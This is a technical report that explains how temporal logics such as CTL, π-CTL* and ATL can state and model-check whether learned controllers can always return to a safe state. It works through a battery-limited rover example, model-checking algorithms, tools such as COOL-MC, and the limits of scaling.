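# Stating and checking that a safe state stays reachable: temporal logic for learned controllers

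## Controllers, their possible futures and two kinds of temporal logic

Recoverability means that a system can still reach a safe state from any state it gets into. A drone over the sea has this property as long as it has enough charge to fly back to land. Most safety requirements instead list forbidden states that the system must never enter. A system can meet such a requirement forever and still enter a state from which it cannot reach a safe one. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing change over time, can express both kinds of requirement in short formulas, and engineers have long used such formulas to check circuits, communication protocols and programs. This report deals with the harder case of systems whose decisions come from machine learning.

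A controller (or policy) is a rule that picks an action from the current state. A thermostat is a controller with a rule simple enough to state in a sentence. Training produces a learned controller, usually a neural network, and its rule is spread over many numerical weights and can't be read directly from them. The controller and the system it controls form a closed loop, in which the state determines the action and the action changes the state. Whether a safe state stays reachable depends on the whole loop, so a network that works well in one vehicle may fail in another with a smaller battery.

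Recovery requirements apply wherever people intend to stop a learned system, take over from it, or get it back. Some are law. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). The button works only if a safe halt is still reachable when somebody presses it. Similarly, a human driver who takes the wheel a second before a crash is too late to prevent it. The simplest recovery requirement is that a vehicle can return to base. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars and never moved again, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

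### A rover with a small battery

The running example is a much simpler rover. It stands on a track at one of the positions 0 to 5, with a dock at 0, and its battery holds 0 to 6 units of charge. Moving one place uses one unit, and waiting uses none. Arriving at the dock immediately refills the battery to 6, and an empty battery anywhere else strands the rover. The rover's state is the pair (x, b) of position and battery charge, which gives 42 pairs in all.

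The dock is x moves away from position x, and each move lowers b by one, so the rover can reach the dock exactly when b ≥ x. The states that satisfy this condition make up the rover's recoverable set.

Now take a controller that drives out from the dock and turns back at position 3. The rover goes through (0,6), (1,5), (2,4), (3,3), (2,2) and (1,1), and the last unit takes it into the dock, where it starts again at (0,6). There is nothing to spare, but it works. (The battery has to be part of the state for this. At position 2 the controller must drive outward with 4 units and homeward with 2, and a rule that used the position alone could not do both.)

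If the controller instead turns back at position 4, the rover passes through the same first four states and then reaches (4,2). The rover still works there and no alarm has gone off, but it can't get home, because it has two units of charge and the journey takes four. It heads back through (3,1) and stops at (2,0). The move from (3,3) to (4,2) made the return impossible, and an alarm triggered by an empty battery goes off two moves after it.

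Checking only for forbidden conditions can also miss the problem entirely. Suppose the controller drives to position 4 and parks there. The battery never runs out, so if "empty away from the dock" is the only forbidden condition, the rover never violates it, even though it can never return to the dock. Training could easily produce such a controller. If practice runs lasted four moves and were scored by distance covered, training would reward exactly the drive to (4,2), and every run would end before the problem showed.

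### Steps, paths and trees

To state any of this in temporal logic, we first describe the rover as a transition system. The standard definition, which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave for programs in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), has three parts: a finite set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow each state in one step, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. The rover needs only two labels, "docked" for position 0 and "stranded" for an empty battery anywhere else.

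Clarke and colleagues also require every state to have at least one successor. A stranded rover meets this requirement because waiting uses no energy, so the successor of (2,0) is (2,0) itself. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is followed by one of its successors. At least one path therefore starts from every state, including (2,0).

Most states have several successors. From (1,5) the rover can wait, go on to (2,4) or go back to the dock. The computation tree shows every possible future. Its root is (0,6), and each node branches to every possible next state. The tree is infinite, although a rover free to choose any move can reach only 12 of the 42 states. The dock is still reachable from seven of these. It is unreachable from the other five, which are (4,2), (5,1), (3,1), (4,0) and (2,0), though the battery still has charge in the first three.

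The meaning of the branches depends on the model. *Computation Tree Logic* (Clouston, 2025) gives three usual reasons for a system to branch: actions by users or the environment, randomness, and parallel processes that run in an unpredictable order. In the rover's tree, the branches are choices that no controller has made yet. Adding the controller that turns at 3 reduces the tree to a single path. This raises the question, taken up later, of whose choices the branches should represent.

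### One future or many

Temporal logics come in two kinds. Emerson and Halpern, in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), trace the difference to two views of time: linear, in which each moment has one possible future, and branching, in which time may split at any moment into alternative courses.

Linear temporal logic, LTL, goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in the 1970s on programs that are meant to run without end. Its formulas describe a single path, and later sections need four of its operators:

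- X p: p holds at the next moment.
- G p: p holds at every moment from now on.
- F p: p holds at some moment from now on. The present counts, so F docked is already true of a rover in the dock.
- p U q ("p until q"): q holds at some moment from now on, and p holds at every moment before that.

An LTL formula holds for a system when all the system's paths satisfy it. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis describe this convention as writing h to mean "on all paths, h". So G ¬stranded (¬ means "not") holds for the rover if no path leads to an empty battery on the open track.

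*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) introduced computation tree logic (CTL), which makes that "on all paths" explicit and adds its counterpart, "on some path". A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on some path from here". In CTL, each temporal operator must come directly after A or E. AX p holds in a state if p holds in every possible next state, and EX p holds if p holds in at least one. AG p means that p is invariant, AF p that it is inevitable, and EF p that it is possible. The until operator takes the letter in front, as in E[p U q]. CTL formulas can be nested because each is true or false of a state, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a path. For example, "some path from here leads to the dock" is a fact about the rover's present state, just as its position is.

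Emerson and Halpern defined CTL* to compare the two kinds of logic. In CTL*, A and E can precede any combination of the temporal operators, so it contains both LTL and CTL.

The E quantifier is unnecessary for many purposes. Emerson and Halpern thought linear time was generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the interesting properties of such a program are the ones that hold on every path. They wanted branching time for cases where one must assert that an alternative path exists, and recoverability is such a case.

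### Reading AG EF safe

The formula AG EF safe means that on all paths (A), at every moment (G), there is some path from there (E) on which at some moment (F) the system is safe. In other words, the system can still reach safety from any state it may have got to. Emerson and colleagues use the same formula with "start" in place of "safe" to state that a system can always be restarted, and they note that LTL cannot express it. The textbook pages that Farzan (2020) uses to teach the subject in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* explain the formula symbol by symbol in much the same way.

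"Safe" in the formula is only a label, and whoever writes the requirement decides which states it applies to. In the rover example, it applies to the states in which the rover is docked.

Three similar formulas are easy to confuse with AG EF safe. AG safe means that the system is safe at every moment on every path, so the rover must never leave the dock. AF safe means that every path is safe at least once. A rover that starts in the dock satisfies this immediately, however badly things go afterwards. AG AF safe is the most plausible alternative. It means that every path from every reachable state leads to safety, so the system keeps coming back whatever happens. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, warns students against writing AG AF when they mean AG EF, which requires only that the system can always return.

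Four fixed controllers and one freer rover show how the formulas differ. The freer rover has no fixed controller and can wait or make any move that leaves it enough battery to get home. All five start at (0,6).

| Rover | AG ¬stranded | AG docked | AG AF docked | AG EF docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the dock | true | true | true | true |
| Turns back at 3 | true | false | true | true |
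| Turns back at 4 | false | false | false | false |
| Drives to 4 and parks | true | false | false | false |
| Any move that keeps b ≥ x | true | false | false | true |

The formula is needed because the parked rover passes the test for forbidden states but fails the test for recoverability. The rover in the last row satisfies AG EF but not AG AF, because it can always return but may stay at (2,4) forever. Which formula is right depends on the use. The owner of a delivery robot probably wants AG AF, because a robot that could come back but never does is of little use. Someone who wants to be able to call the robot back at any time wants AG EF, and would find AG AF too strict, because a robot fails it if it may stay out for as long as it has work to do.

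Clouston's rules for moving a "not" inward turn the negation of AG p into EF ¬p and the negation of EF p into AG ¬p. Applied in turn, they show that AG EF safe is false exactly when EF AG ¬safe is true, meaning that some path leads to a state from which no path reaches a safe state. This is an exact definition of a point of no return, and (4,2) is one. Model checkers, the programs that test formulas against transition systems, determine whether a finite system satisfies AG EF safe by searching backwards from the safe states.

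The until operator can express the requirement that the route back to a safe state avoids forbidden states. AG E[¬forbidden U safe] means that from every reachable state, some route reaches a safe state without passing through a forbidden one first. If no state is both forbidden and safe, this is equivalent to requiring both AG ¬forbidden and AG EF safe. Every state on a route from a reachable state is also reachable, so AG ¬forbidden already ensures that the route contains no forbidden states.

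### What a proof is about

All of this was about a table of moves, and a real rover is not a table of moves. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have a useful way of keeping the two apart. They propose that AI systems in critical uses should come with quantitative guarantees, and they divide the work of producing one into three parts. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world around it. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. (They use "safety" broadly, for whatever matters most in correct behaviour. In formal methods the word has a narrower sense, roughly that nothing bad ever happens.)

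For the rover, the specification is AG EF docked, the world model is the rule that each move uses one unit, and the verifier is whatever procedure computes the last column of the table. The verdict on the controller that turns at 3 is correct under this model. Suppose, however, that soft sand on a slope between positions 1 and 2 makes the homeward move across it use two units. The rover still turns at (3,3) and reaches (2,2), but it runs out at (1,0), one place short of the dock. The proof was valid, but its world model did not include the sand.

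Engineers who drive real rovers check against models too. In December 2025, Perseverance made the first AI-planned drives on Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the team first ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. This simulation tested only the planned drives, whereas a proof would cover every state the rover could reach, but both depend on the model in the same way. Anthropic's model Claude had planned the route from overhead images. Anthropic reports that when the engineers reviewed the route, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and they adjusted the plan there.

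Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model is still useful, because every method of making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts those beliefs where people can inspect them. They also show, in a simple case, how to account for doubt about the model in the conclusion. If the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99.4 percent for the rover's six-move round trip and about 55 percent for a hundred round trips. But the G in AG EF safe covers an unlimited number of steps, and the bound approaches zero as n grows. The rover may still satisfy the formula, but the bound no longer guarantees anything. Carrying the unbounded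 formula over from the model to the world therefore requires a better argument than a small error rate per step.

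## How a model checker decides whether a safe state stays reachable

For a system with finitely many states, a short algorithm can decide exactly whether AG EF safe holds. It works from the inside of the formula outwards. It first finds the states that satisfy EF safe and labels them, then uses those labels to evaluate AG. Randour teaches model checking for all of CTL this way. The algorithm finds the set of states in which each part of the formula holds, and the system passes if its starting states are in the set for the whole formula.

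### Backwards from the dock

To find the states that satisfy EF safe, a model checker starts with the set of safe states and adds every state that has at least one successor in the set. It repeats this in rounds until one adds nothing. After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states that can reach a safe state in at most i steps. The process always ends because there are finitely many states.

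Here is the search on the full table of 42 states, with every move that the battery allows.

| Round | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | position 0, any charge | 7 |
| 1 | position 1, b ≥ 1 | 13 |
| 2 | position 2, b ≥ 2 | 18 |
| 3 | position 3, b ≥ 3 | 22 |
| 4 | position 4, b ≥ 4 | 25 |
| 5 | position 5, b ≥ 5 | 27 |
| 6 | none | 27 |

So 27 states satisfy EF docked and 15 don't. These 27 are the recoverable set b ≥ x from before, but the search found them from the list of steps alone, without any reasoning about distances and charges. The state (2,1), for example, is never added, because its two moves lead to (1,0) and (3,0), and the rover is stranded in both.

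The checker still has to handle the AG operator, because a rover in one of the 27 states may step out of them next. The checker removes every state that has a step leading outside the set. Each removal can cause steps that used to stay inside the set to lead out of it, so the checker repeats this pass until nothing changes.

For a rover free to make any move, the set shrinks from 27 states to 18, then 8, then 2, then 1. The first round removes (3,3) because the rover can move from there to (4,2). The second removes (2,4) because it can lead to (3,3), the third removes (1,5), and the fourth removes the starting state (0,6), so AG EF docked is false for this rover. Only (0,0) remains, where the rover is in the dock with an empty battery and can't move because only arriving recharges it. This state satisfies the formula, but a rover in it can do nothing useful. If we forbid every move that would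 break b ≥ x, no step leaves the 27 states, so the first round removes nothing and the formula is true.

### The formula behind the two passes

Both passes compute a fixed point, meaning a set that a given rule leaves unchanged. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, write the whole computation as one formula, which in this report's notation is

νX.((µY. safe ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X)

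The µ stands for the smallest set that satisfies the equation after it, and the ν for the largest. Y is the smallest set that contains the safe states and every state with a successor in Y. X is the largest set whose members all belong to Y and have all their successors in X.

Y must be the smallest solution and X the largest. The largest solution for Y would be all 42 states, since every state has a successor among the 42. Even (2,0) would qualify, because it is its own successor. In the smallest solution, every member has a finite route to the dock. The smallest solution for X would be the empty set, because no state has all its successors in an empty set, and the formula would then be false of every system, including a rover that never leaves the dock.

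Clarke and colleagues showed in 1986 that the time for checking a CTL formula grows linearly with both the size of the state graph and the length of the formula. The two passes show why. The definition of Y doesn't use X, so the checker computes Y only once, and with sensible bookkeeping each pass looks at each step of the model only once (the rover has 102 steps, counting waits). LTL formulas can take longer to check. Kupferman and Vardi point out that the usual symbolic method translates them into fixed points that depend on each other, and evaluating those takes time quadratic in the size of the model.

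### Loading a trained controller

The description so far leaves out the controller. If the number of states is finite, adding it is easy because nobody has to understand the network. The model checker starts in the initial state, feeds that state to the network, and reads off the action. It adds the states this action can lead to and discards the steps that belong to all other actions. It repeats this in each new state until no new ones appear, then runs the two passes on the remaining states and steps.

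With the controller that turns back at 3, the model has six states and six steps, which form a cycle through the dock. Searching backwards from (0,6) finds all six states, so AG EF docked is true. With the controller that turns back at 4, the model has seven states, the last of which is (2,0) with a step to itself. No step leads back to (0,6), so the backward search finds only that starting state. Its one successor, (1,5), doesn't satisfy EF docked, so AG EF docked is false.

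(In the full table, (1,5) did satisfy EF docked. Both answers are right, and they differ over whose moves count as possible, which is the subject of the next section.)

The tool COOL-MC does this for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used it on a model of three bridges that share a repair budget over 20 years. The controller was a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The full model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, because the budget can allow up to 63 combinations of repairs in a given year. Once Gross had loaded the controller, which picks one combination per state, 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions remained for the query about a bridge failing. Building that model and checking it took 51 seconds. (The query asked for a probability, which a later section covers, but the loading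 works the same way for a yes-or-no formula.)

How much loading a controller shrinks the model depends on the system. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, loaded a controller into a model of sepsis treatment in which what happens to the patient depends heavily on chance. All 717 states stayed reachable, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

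COOL-MC skips states that are irrelevant to the property being checked, but this probably helps less with recoverability than with simpler properties. Its model for "some bridge becomes poor" has only 5,174 states, presumably because nothing after the first poor rating can change the answer. For AG EF safe, the checker can't stop at a safe state. The rover that turns at 4, for example, starts in a safe state, so stopping there would leave every later state unchecked.

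COOL-MC also needs a controller that has a finite list of actions and no memory, so its action depends only on the current state. For a controller with memory, Gross suggests writing the relevant history into the state, which works but increases the number of states. *COOL-MC* (2022), which introduced the tool, also allows a controller that permits several actions in a state, like the rover that may make any move that keeps b ≥ x. The loaded model then keeps a branch for each permitted action, and the checker returns a best and a worst case.

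If the bridge controller picks repairs that exceed the budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable combination on its list. The result therefore holds for the network together with that substitution rule, and a city that installed the network with a different rule would have a different closed loop.

### What counts as evidence

When a model checker finds that an LTL formula is false, one path that violates the formula is enough to show an engineer what went wrong. That isn't enough for AG EF safe, because a recording of a rover that stays away looks the same whether the rover couldn't come back or just didn't. For example, the rover that keeps b ≥ x satisfies AG EF safe even if it waits at (2,4) forever.

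Evidence of a failure needs a path to a state from which the dock can't be reached, and a proof that it can't be reached from there. The proof is harder to write down than the path because it has to show that certain steps don't exist. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) records this by marking each state in the evidence as closed if the evidence includes all its outgoing steps, and as open if there may be others. Open states are enough to show a route to the dock, since further steps can't remove the route. To refute EF docked at a state, however, the evidence must contain every state reachable from it, and all of them must be closed and not docked.

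For the rover that can make any move, the path is (0,6), (1,5), (2,4), (3,3), (4,2). The closed part consists of the five states from which the dock is out of reach:

- From (4,2) the rover can move to (3,1) or (5,1).
- From (3,1) it can move to (2,0) or (4,0).
- From (5,1) it can move to (4,0).
- From (2,0) and (4,0) it can't move at all.

It can also wait in each of the five states. That makes ten steps, and a reader can check in a minute that they all stay among the five states. The evidence is shorter for the controller that turns at 4, because each state then has only one step, and the steps look like an ordinary path ending in a loop at (2,0). This path still proves more than a recording would, because querying the network has shown that the controller takes no other steps.

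Evidence that the formula is true must include a route to safety from every reachable state. Because these routes overlap, the model checker only needs to store, for each state outside the dock, one step that brings the rover closer to the dock and the round in which the backward search added the state. The round numbers decrease along every route, so no route can loop. Rensink proves that one can always merge the evidence for a single formula across all states in this way, and notes that a model checker can record it without extra work while it marks the states.

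Rensink's nested example is a small board game in which a player can go round a loop of four states forever without winning, even though a win is always reachable. The evidence for this is the loop and a route from it to a win. Rensink concedes that pictures of such evidence help people only when the model is small. Nobody is going to read through 27,856 bridge states, but a short separate program could, without relying on the model checker that produced the evidence. Evidence that can be checked this way is close to the auditable certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier.

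### Ten to the power of d

The checking time is proportional to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. A real rover's position and charge are continuous, so the obvious way to make a finite table is to divide each quantity into, say, ten ranges and treat each combination of ranges as one state, or cell. Two quantities give 100 cells, three give 1,000, and d quantities give 10^d. The cells can also make the answer wrong, as a later section explains.

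A simple model of a drone needs twelve quantities, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each quantity into ten ranges gives a trillion cells. At a million queries to the network per second, visiting every cell would take between eleven and twelve days, which might be acceptable. But ten ranges are very coarse for a drone that has to land on a roof. With a hundred ranges each, there are 10^24 cells, and visiting them all at the same rate would take more than 30 billion years.

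Loading the controller helps only to the extent that the controller keeps the system out of most cells. Switching to linear time does not avoid the problem either. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the standard method for LTL, which combines the model with an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a path has fulfilled. The combination can be exponentially larger than the model alone, and they judge it intractable for systems with many dimensions or long horizons. The tools that scale best check one decision at a time and do not examine later steps. Such a tool would not flag moving outward at (3,3) unless someone had already supplied the recoverable set.

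Hardware engineers faced the same growth in the number of states decades ago and found a partial solution. The early model checkers could handle only a few thousand states, according to Clarke, Grumberg and Long's *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*. By 2005, Kupferman and Vardi described tools that handle 10^120 states and beyond. Those tools store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram instead of listing each state. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the state, and each path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram keeps one copy. A second diagram stores the steps of the system, and each round of the backward search is an operation on the two diagrams.

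The recoverable set b ≥ x shows how much space this can save. Suppose position and charge are both 20-bit numbers, which makes about a trillion states. Two numbers can be compared by going through their bits from the most significant down and stopping at the first difference, so a diagram that alternates between the bits of b and the bits of x needs only 59 tests. A diagram that instead reads all of b before any of x has to distinguish every value of b, and needs about three million tests.

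Some sets have no small diagram under any variable order. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no type of decision diagram stays small for every system and formula. Circuits and protocols often have enough regular structure to avoid this worst case, but trained networks mostly lack it. The checker still needs the network as a diagram, because querying the network state by state would again mean handling a trillion states one by one.

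The problem arises even with a single neuron. In the simplest kind, each input is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. After half of the n inputs have been read, the diagram must record the running total. With irregular weights, nearly every combination of those inputs gives a different total, so the diagram can have to distinguish about 2^(n/2) totals. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima proved in *On the size of ordered binary decision diagrams representing threshold functions* that some functions of this kind need exponentially large diagrams, even with the best order of inputs.

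Rounding the weights helps because it leaves fewer possible totals, but each extra digit of precision allows about ten times as many. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, measured this on a neuron with 256 inputs that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With two-digit weights, the neuron was right 98.6 percent of the time and its diagram was manageable. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Ordinary 32-bit weights have about seven digits, and the bridge controller has 2,048 hidden neurons.

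Shi and colleagues compiled an entire small image classifier, whose inputs and neurons were all binary, into a related kind of diagram with 5,900 nodes. A builder could train a controller under the same restrictions to make it checkable, but would then have to deploy that restricted network. Rounding an ordinary network after training gives a diagram of a different controller, and the two may differ by one move at (3,3).

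## Whose choices count as a possible path

When a fixed controller runs in a deterministic environment, each state of the closed loop has one successor, so only one path starts there. Anything that holds on some path from that state also holds on all of them, so E and A mean the same thing. AG EF safe is then equivalent to AG AF safe, and means only that the controller keeps returning to safety by itself. This is why each of the four fixed controllers compared earlier got the same verdict on both formulas, and only the rover that was free to choose its moves got different ones.

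People usually want to know whether the rover could still be brought home. Suppose a controller drives it to (2,4) and waits there forever. Home is two moves away and the rover has charge for four, so an operator could call it back at any time. But a model checker that loads the controller keeps only the steps the controller takes, so it finds AG EF docked false. It finds the same for a rover parked at (4,2), which nobody can call back. The check can't distinguish the two cases because it has discarded the moves that would take the first rover home.

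This is also why (1,5) got two different verdicts in the previous section. E ranged first over every move the battery allows, and then only over the moves of the controller that turns back at 4.

### Keeping both sets of steps

Baral and Zhao (2004), in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, keep both sets of steps in the model and give each its own quantifiers. They wanted to state goals such as "try your best to reach p" for robots whose actions may have more than one outcome. CTL* did not suit this purpose because EF p is true wherever some actions could lead to p, and AF p is false wherever some actions could avoid p, in both cases even if the robot's policy never takes those actions.

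Their logic, π-CTL*, is CTL* with a policy π added. Let Φ(a, s) be the set of states that action a may lead to from state s, and let π(s) be the action the policy picks in s. There are two transition relations:

- R(s, s′) holds if s′ is in Φ(a, s) for some action a.
- Rπ(s, s′) holds if s′ is in Φ(π(s), s).

R contains every physically possible step, including steps caused by something outside the robot. Rπ contains only the steps that can happen while the policy is in charge. A and E range over the paths of R, as before, and two new quantifiers, Aπ and Eπ, range over the paths of Rπ. A formula can nest all four quantifiers. Since every step in Rπ is also in R, Eφ is true whenever Eπφ is true.

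Baral and Zhao keep the two usual quantifiers over all physically possible paths and add two over the policy's paths, because some goals need both kinds. Recoverability, for example, can be written as AπG EF safe, which means that from every state this controller can get the system into, some physically possible path leads to a safe state, whether or not the controller would take it.

Their example has five states, and p is true only in s4. In each state the robot can also do nothing and stay where it is, and it does so wherever its policy names no action. The other actions are:

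- In s1, a1 leads to s2 or s3, and a6 leads to s5.
- In s2, a2 leads to s4, a5 leads to s4 or s5, and a7 leads to s4 or back to s2.
- In s3, a3 leads to s4 or s5, and a4 leads to s5.

Nothing leads out of s5, so it is the point of no return. Baral and Zhao compare seven policies, and the table shows the results of evaluating three formulas for each.

| Policy | Actions in s1, s2, s3 | EπF p from s1 | AπG (EF p → EπF p) from s1 | AπG EπF p from s2 |
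|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | a1, a2, a3 | true | true | true |
| π2 | a1, a5, a3 | true | true | false |
| π3 | a6, none, none | false | false | false |
| π4 | a1, a2, a4 | true | false | true |
| π5 | a1, a5, a4 | true | false | false |
| π6 | a1, a7, a3 | true | true | true |
| π7 | a1, a7, a4 | true | false | true |

EF p is true in s1 under all seven policies, including π3, which goes directly to s5. EπF p rules out only π3. The last column distinguishes a7 from a5, neither of which guarantees p. If a7 fails, the robot can always try it again, but after one bad outcome of a5 it can no longer reach a state where p holds.

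The formula in the fourth column comes closest to "try your best". It requires the policy to keep some chance of reaching p wherever p is still possible. Policies that take a4 in s3 fail, because a4 removes any chance of reaching p when a3 might have worked. But π2 passes, although it takes a5, which can put the robot in s5, when a2 would have been certain to succeed. Once the robot is in s5, EF p is false and the condition no longer requires anything. This formula would therefore make a poor recovery requirement, since it permits a policy to take an unnecessary risk of making p unreachable.

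AπG EF p rules out the gamble. None of the seven policies satisfies it from s1, because each can end in s5. A policy that stays in s1 forever satisfies it.

The rover that waits at (2,4) is the same case. It passes through (0,6), (1,5) and (2,4), and the dock is within range from all three, so AπG EF docked is true. AπG EπF docked is false, because the controller's only path from (2,4) stays there. Both formulas are false for the rover parked at (4,2) and true for the one that turns back at 3. Plain AG EF docked is false for all of them. Its outer A ranges over R, which includes the step from (3,3) to (4,2) even when the controller never takes it, so the result depends only on the machine.

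Checking AπG EF docked takes the same two passes as before, but the passes now use different lists of steps. The backward search runs over R and finds the 27 recoverable states. The model checker then follows the controller forward and confirms that the three states the controller visits are among those 27. This takes more computation than it appears to, because loading the controller no longer shrinks the backward search. For the bridge controller in the previous section, the backward search would have to cover the full model, which has more than 200 times as many transitions as the loaded one.

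### Good wind and bad wind

So far the rover's moves have always succeeded. Suppose now that wind can make a move fail, and that the rover then stays where it is but still uses a unit of charge. A move toward home from (3,3) leads to (2,2) if it succeeds and to (3,2) if it fails, and both steps belong to R.

EF docked is still true at (3,3) because the rover docks on the one path where all three moves succeed, although a single failure would leave it with too little charge. E requires only one such path, so the set of states that satisfy EF docked is still b ≥ x, however strong the wind. A covers every path, including those on which every move fails. AG EF docked therefore requires that, whatever the wind does, the rover only reaches states from which it could still dock if the wind were favorable from then on.

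If there is no limit on failures, AπG EπF docked is false for every controller that ever tries to leave the dock. The first move may succeed and put the rover at (1,5). If every later attempt fails, the rover stays at position 1 and loses a unit of battery each time, until the controller stops trying or the battery is empty. From then on, no path under that controller leads back to the dock.

AπG EF docked is still satisfiable, but by the wrong controllers. One such controller moves outward as long as a successful move would leave b ≥ x, and otherwise waits. In calm weather it ends up at (3,3). With failures it stops nearer to the dock or with less charge, but b ≥ x holds in every state it can reach, so AπG EF docked is true. Yet if an operator calls it home from (3,3), one gust strands it. The outer A covers only failures of moves that the controller makes, and the controller makes no moves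 after it parks. In unlimited wind, the only controllers that leave the dock and satisfy this formula are ones that at some point stop moving with enough charge for a calm trip home.

### When luck is an acceptable assumption

AI planning researchers have long treated AπG EπF p as a reasonable goal in its own right. A robot arm may drop a block any number of times, so no plan can guarantee that it ends up holding the block, but "pick up a block until succeed" is still a sensible plan. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, 1999) defined such plans in temporal logic. A plan is strong cyclic if its executions can always still finish, and any that finish have achieved the goal. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) compared strong cyclic plans with weak plans, which may reach the goal (EπF p),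 and strong plans, which must reach it (AπF p). They built a planner that finds all three kinds with the set-based methods that hardware model checkers use.

Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, describe strong, weak and strong cyclic plans as games over the outcomes of actions. A hostile player picks all the outcomes in a strong plan, while a friendly player picks them all in a weak plan. In a strong cyclic plan, the hostile player goes first but must hand over permanently to the friendly player after some finite number of actions. They prove that further alternation between the players gives no new kind of plan when the goal is to reach some state.

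The condition suits the arm but not the rover because only the rover loses something when a move fails. The arm can drop the block a hundred times and still try again, so the hostile player in the game can delay success but not prevent it. Each of the rover's failed moves uses charge, and a single hostile outcome at (3,3) leaves the friendly player with a rover that can no longer reach the dock. If failed moves used no charge, the controller that turns at 3 would satisfy AπG EπF docked in any wind, because it would still visit only its usual six states.

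It would not satisfy AπG AπF docked, since the wind could hold it at (2,2) forever. To get from "can always still return" to "will return", we need a fairness assumption, namely that an action repeated forever doesn't fail forever. This can be a restriction on which paths count, or it can come from treating the outcomes as random. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) shows that for goals of reaching a state, the same policies succeed under both versions, though this may not hold for LTL goals in general. A later section covers wind with actual probabilities.

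### A way back that needs no luck

Someone who may have to bring the rover home in bad weather needs a stronger inner half than EF, and π-CTL* can't express one. In *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (2006), Baral and Zhao prove this with two systems, each with a state s1 where p is false and a state s2 where p is true. In both, taking action a2 in s1 may lead to s2 or may do nothing. The first system also has an action a1 that always leads from s1 to s2. Under a policy that uses a2, the two systems have the same R and the same Rπ, because a1 only adds a step from s1 to s2 that a2 already provides. Every π-CTL* formula therefore has the same truth value in both, even though only the first system has a guaranteed way to reach p. The formulas can't distinguish the systems because R records which steps are possible, but not whether the robot or chance decides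 them.

Their remedy is a quantifier over policies, written EP. EP f is true in a state if f is true there under some policy, and inside f, Aπ and Eπ refer to that policy. EP AπF docked therefore means that under some policy the rover eventually docks on every path. AπG EP AπF docked means that such a policy exists in every state the present controller can reach.

Researchers in verification had met the problem ten years earlier. In *Module Checking* (1996), Kupferman and Vardi describe two drinks machines that boil water and then make coffee or tea. The first machine makes the choice itself, and the model doesn't specify how. The second lets the customer choose. Both have the same computation tree, so both satisfy AG EF tea under model checking. Kupferman and Vardi accept this result for the first machine but not for the second, because if all the customers want coffee, the second machine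 will never serve tea.

They call the first machine a closed system and the second an open one. Module checking, their method for open systems, marks each state as one where either the system or its environment decides the next step. A formula must then hold in every tree that results from cutting away some of the environment's options, as long as at least one option remains at each of its states. For most CTL formulas this is far harder than ordinary model checking, and in the worst case takes exponential time. For AG EF safe it is still linear, and needs only a small change to the formula given earlier for the two passes:

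νX.((µY. safe ∨ (sys ∧ EX Y) ∨ (env ∧ AX Y)) ∧ AX X)

A state where the system decides (sys) joins the set Y if at least one of its successors is in Y, while a state where the environment decides (env) joins only if all its successors are in Y. To apply this to the rover, we split each step in two. The rover picks a move, and then the wind determines whether the move succeeds.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines ATL, a logic in which the formula itself specifies whose choices count. ATL allows any number of players, each of which controls some of the choices. The formula ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩F docked means that the rover has a strategy that gets it to the dock whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule for picking moves that may use the whole history of the run. CTL's quantifiers are the two extremes, with E corresponding to all the players cooperating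 to make the formula true and A to none of them doing so.

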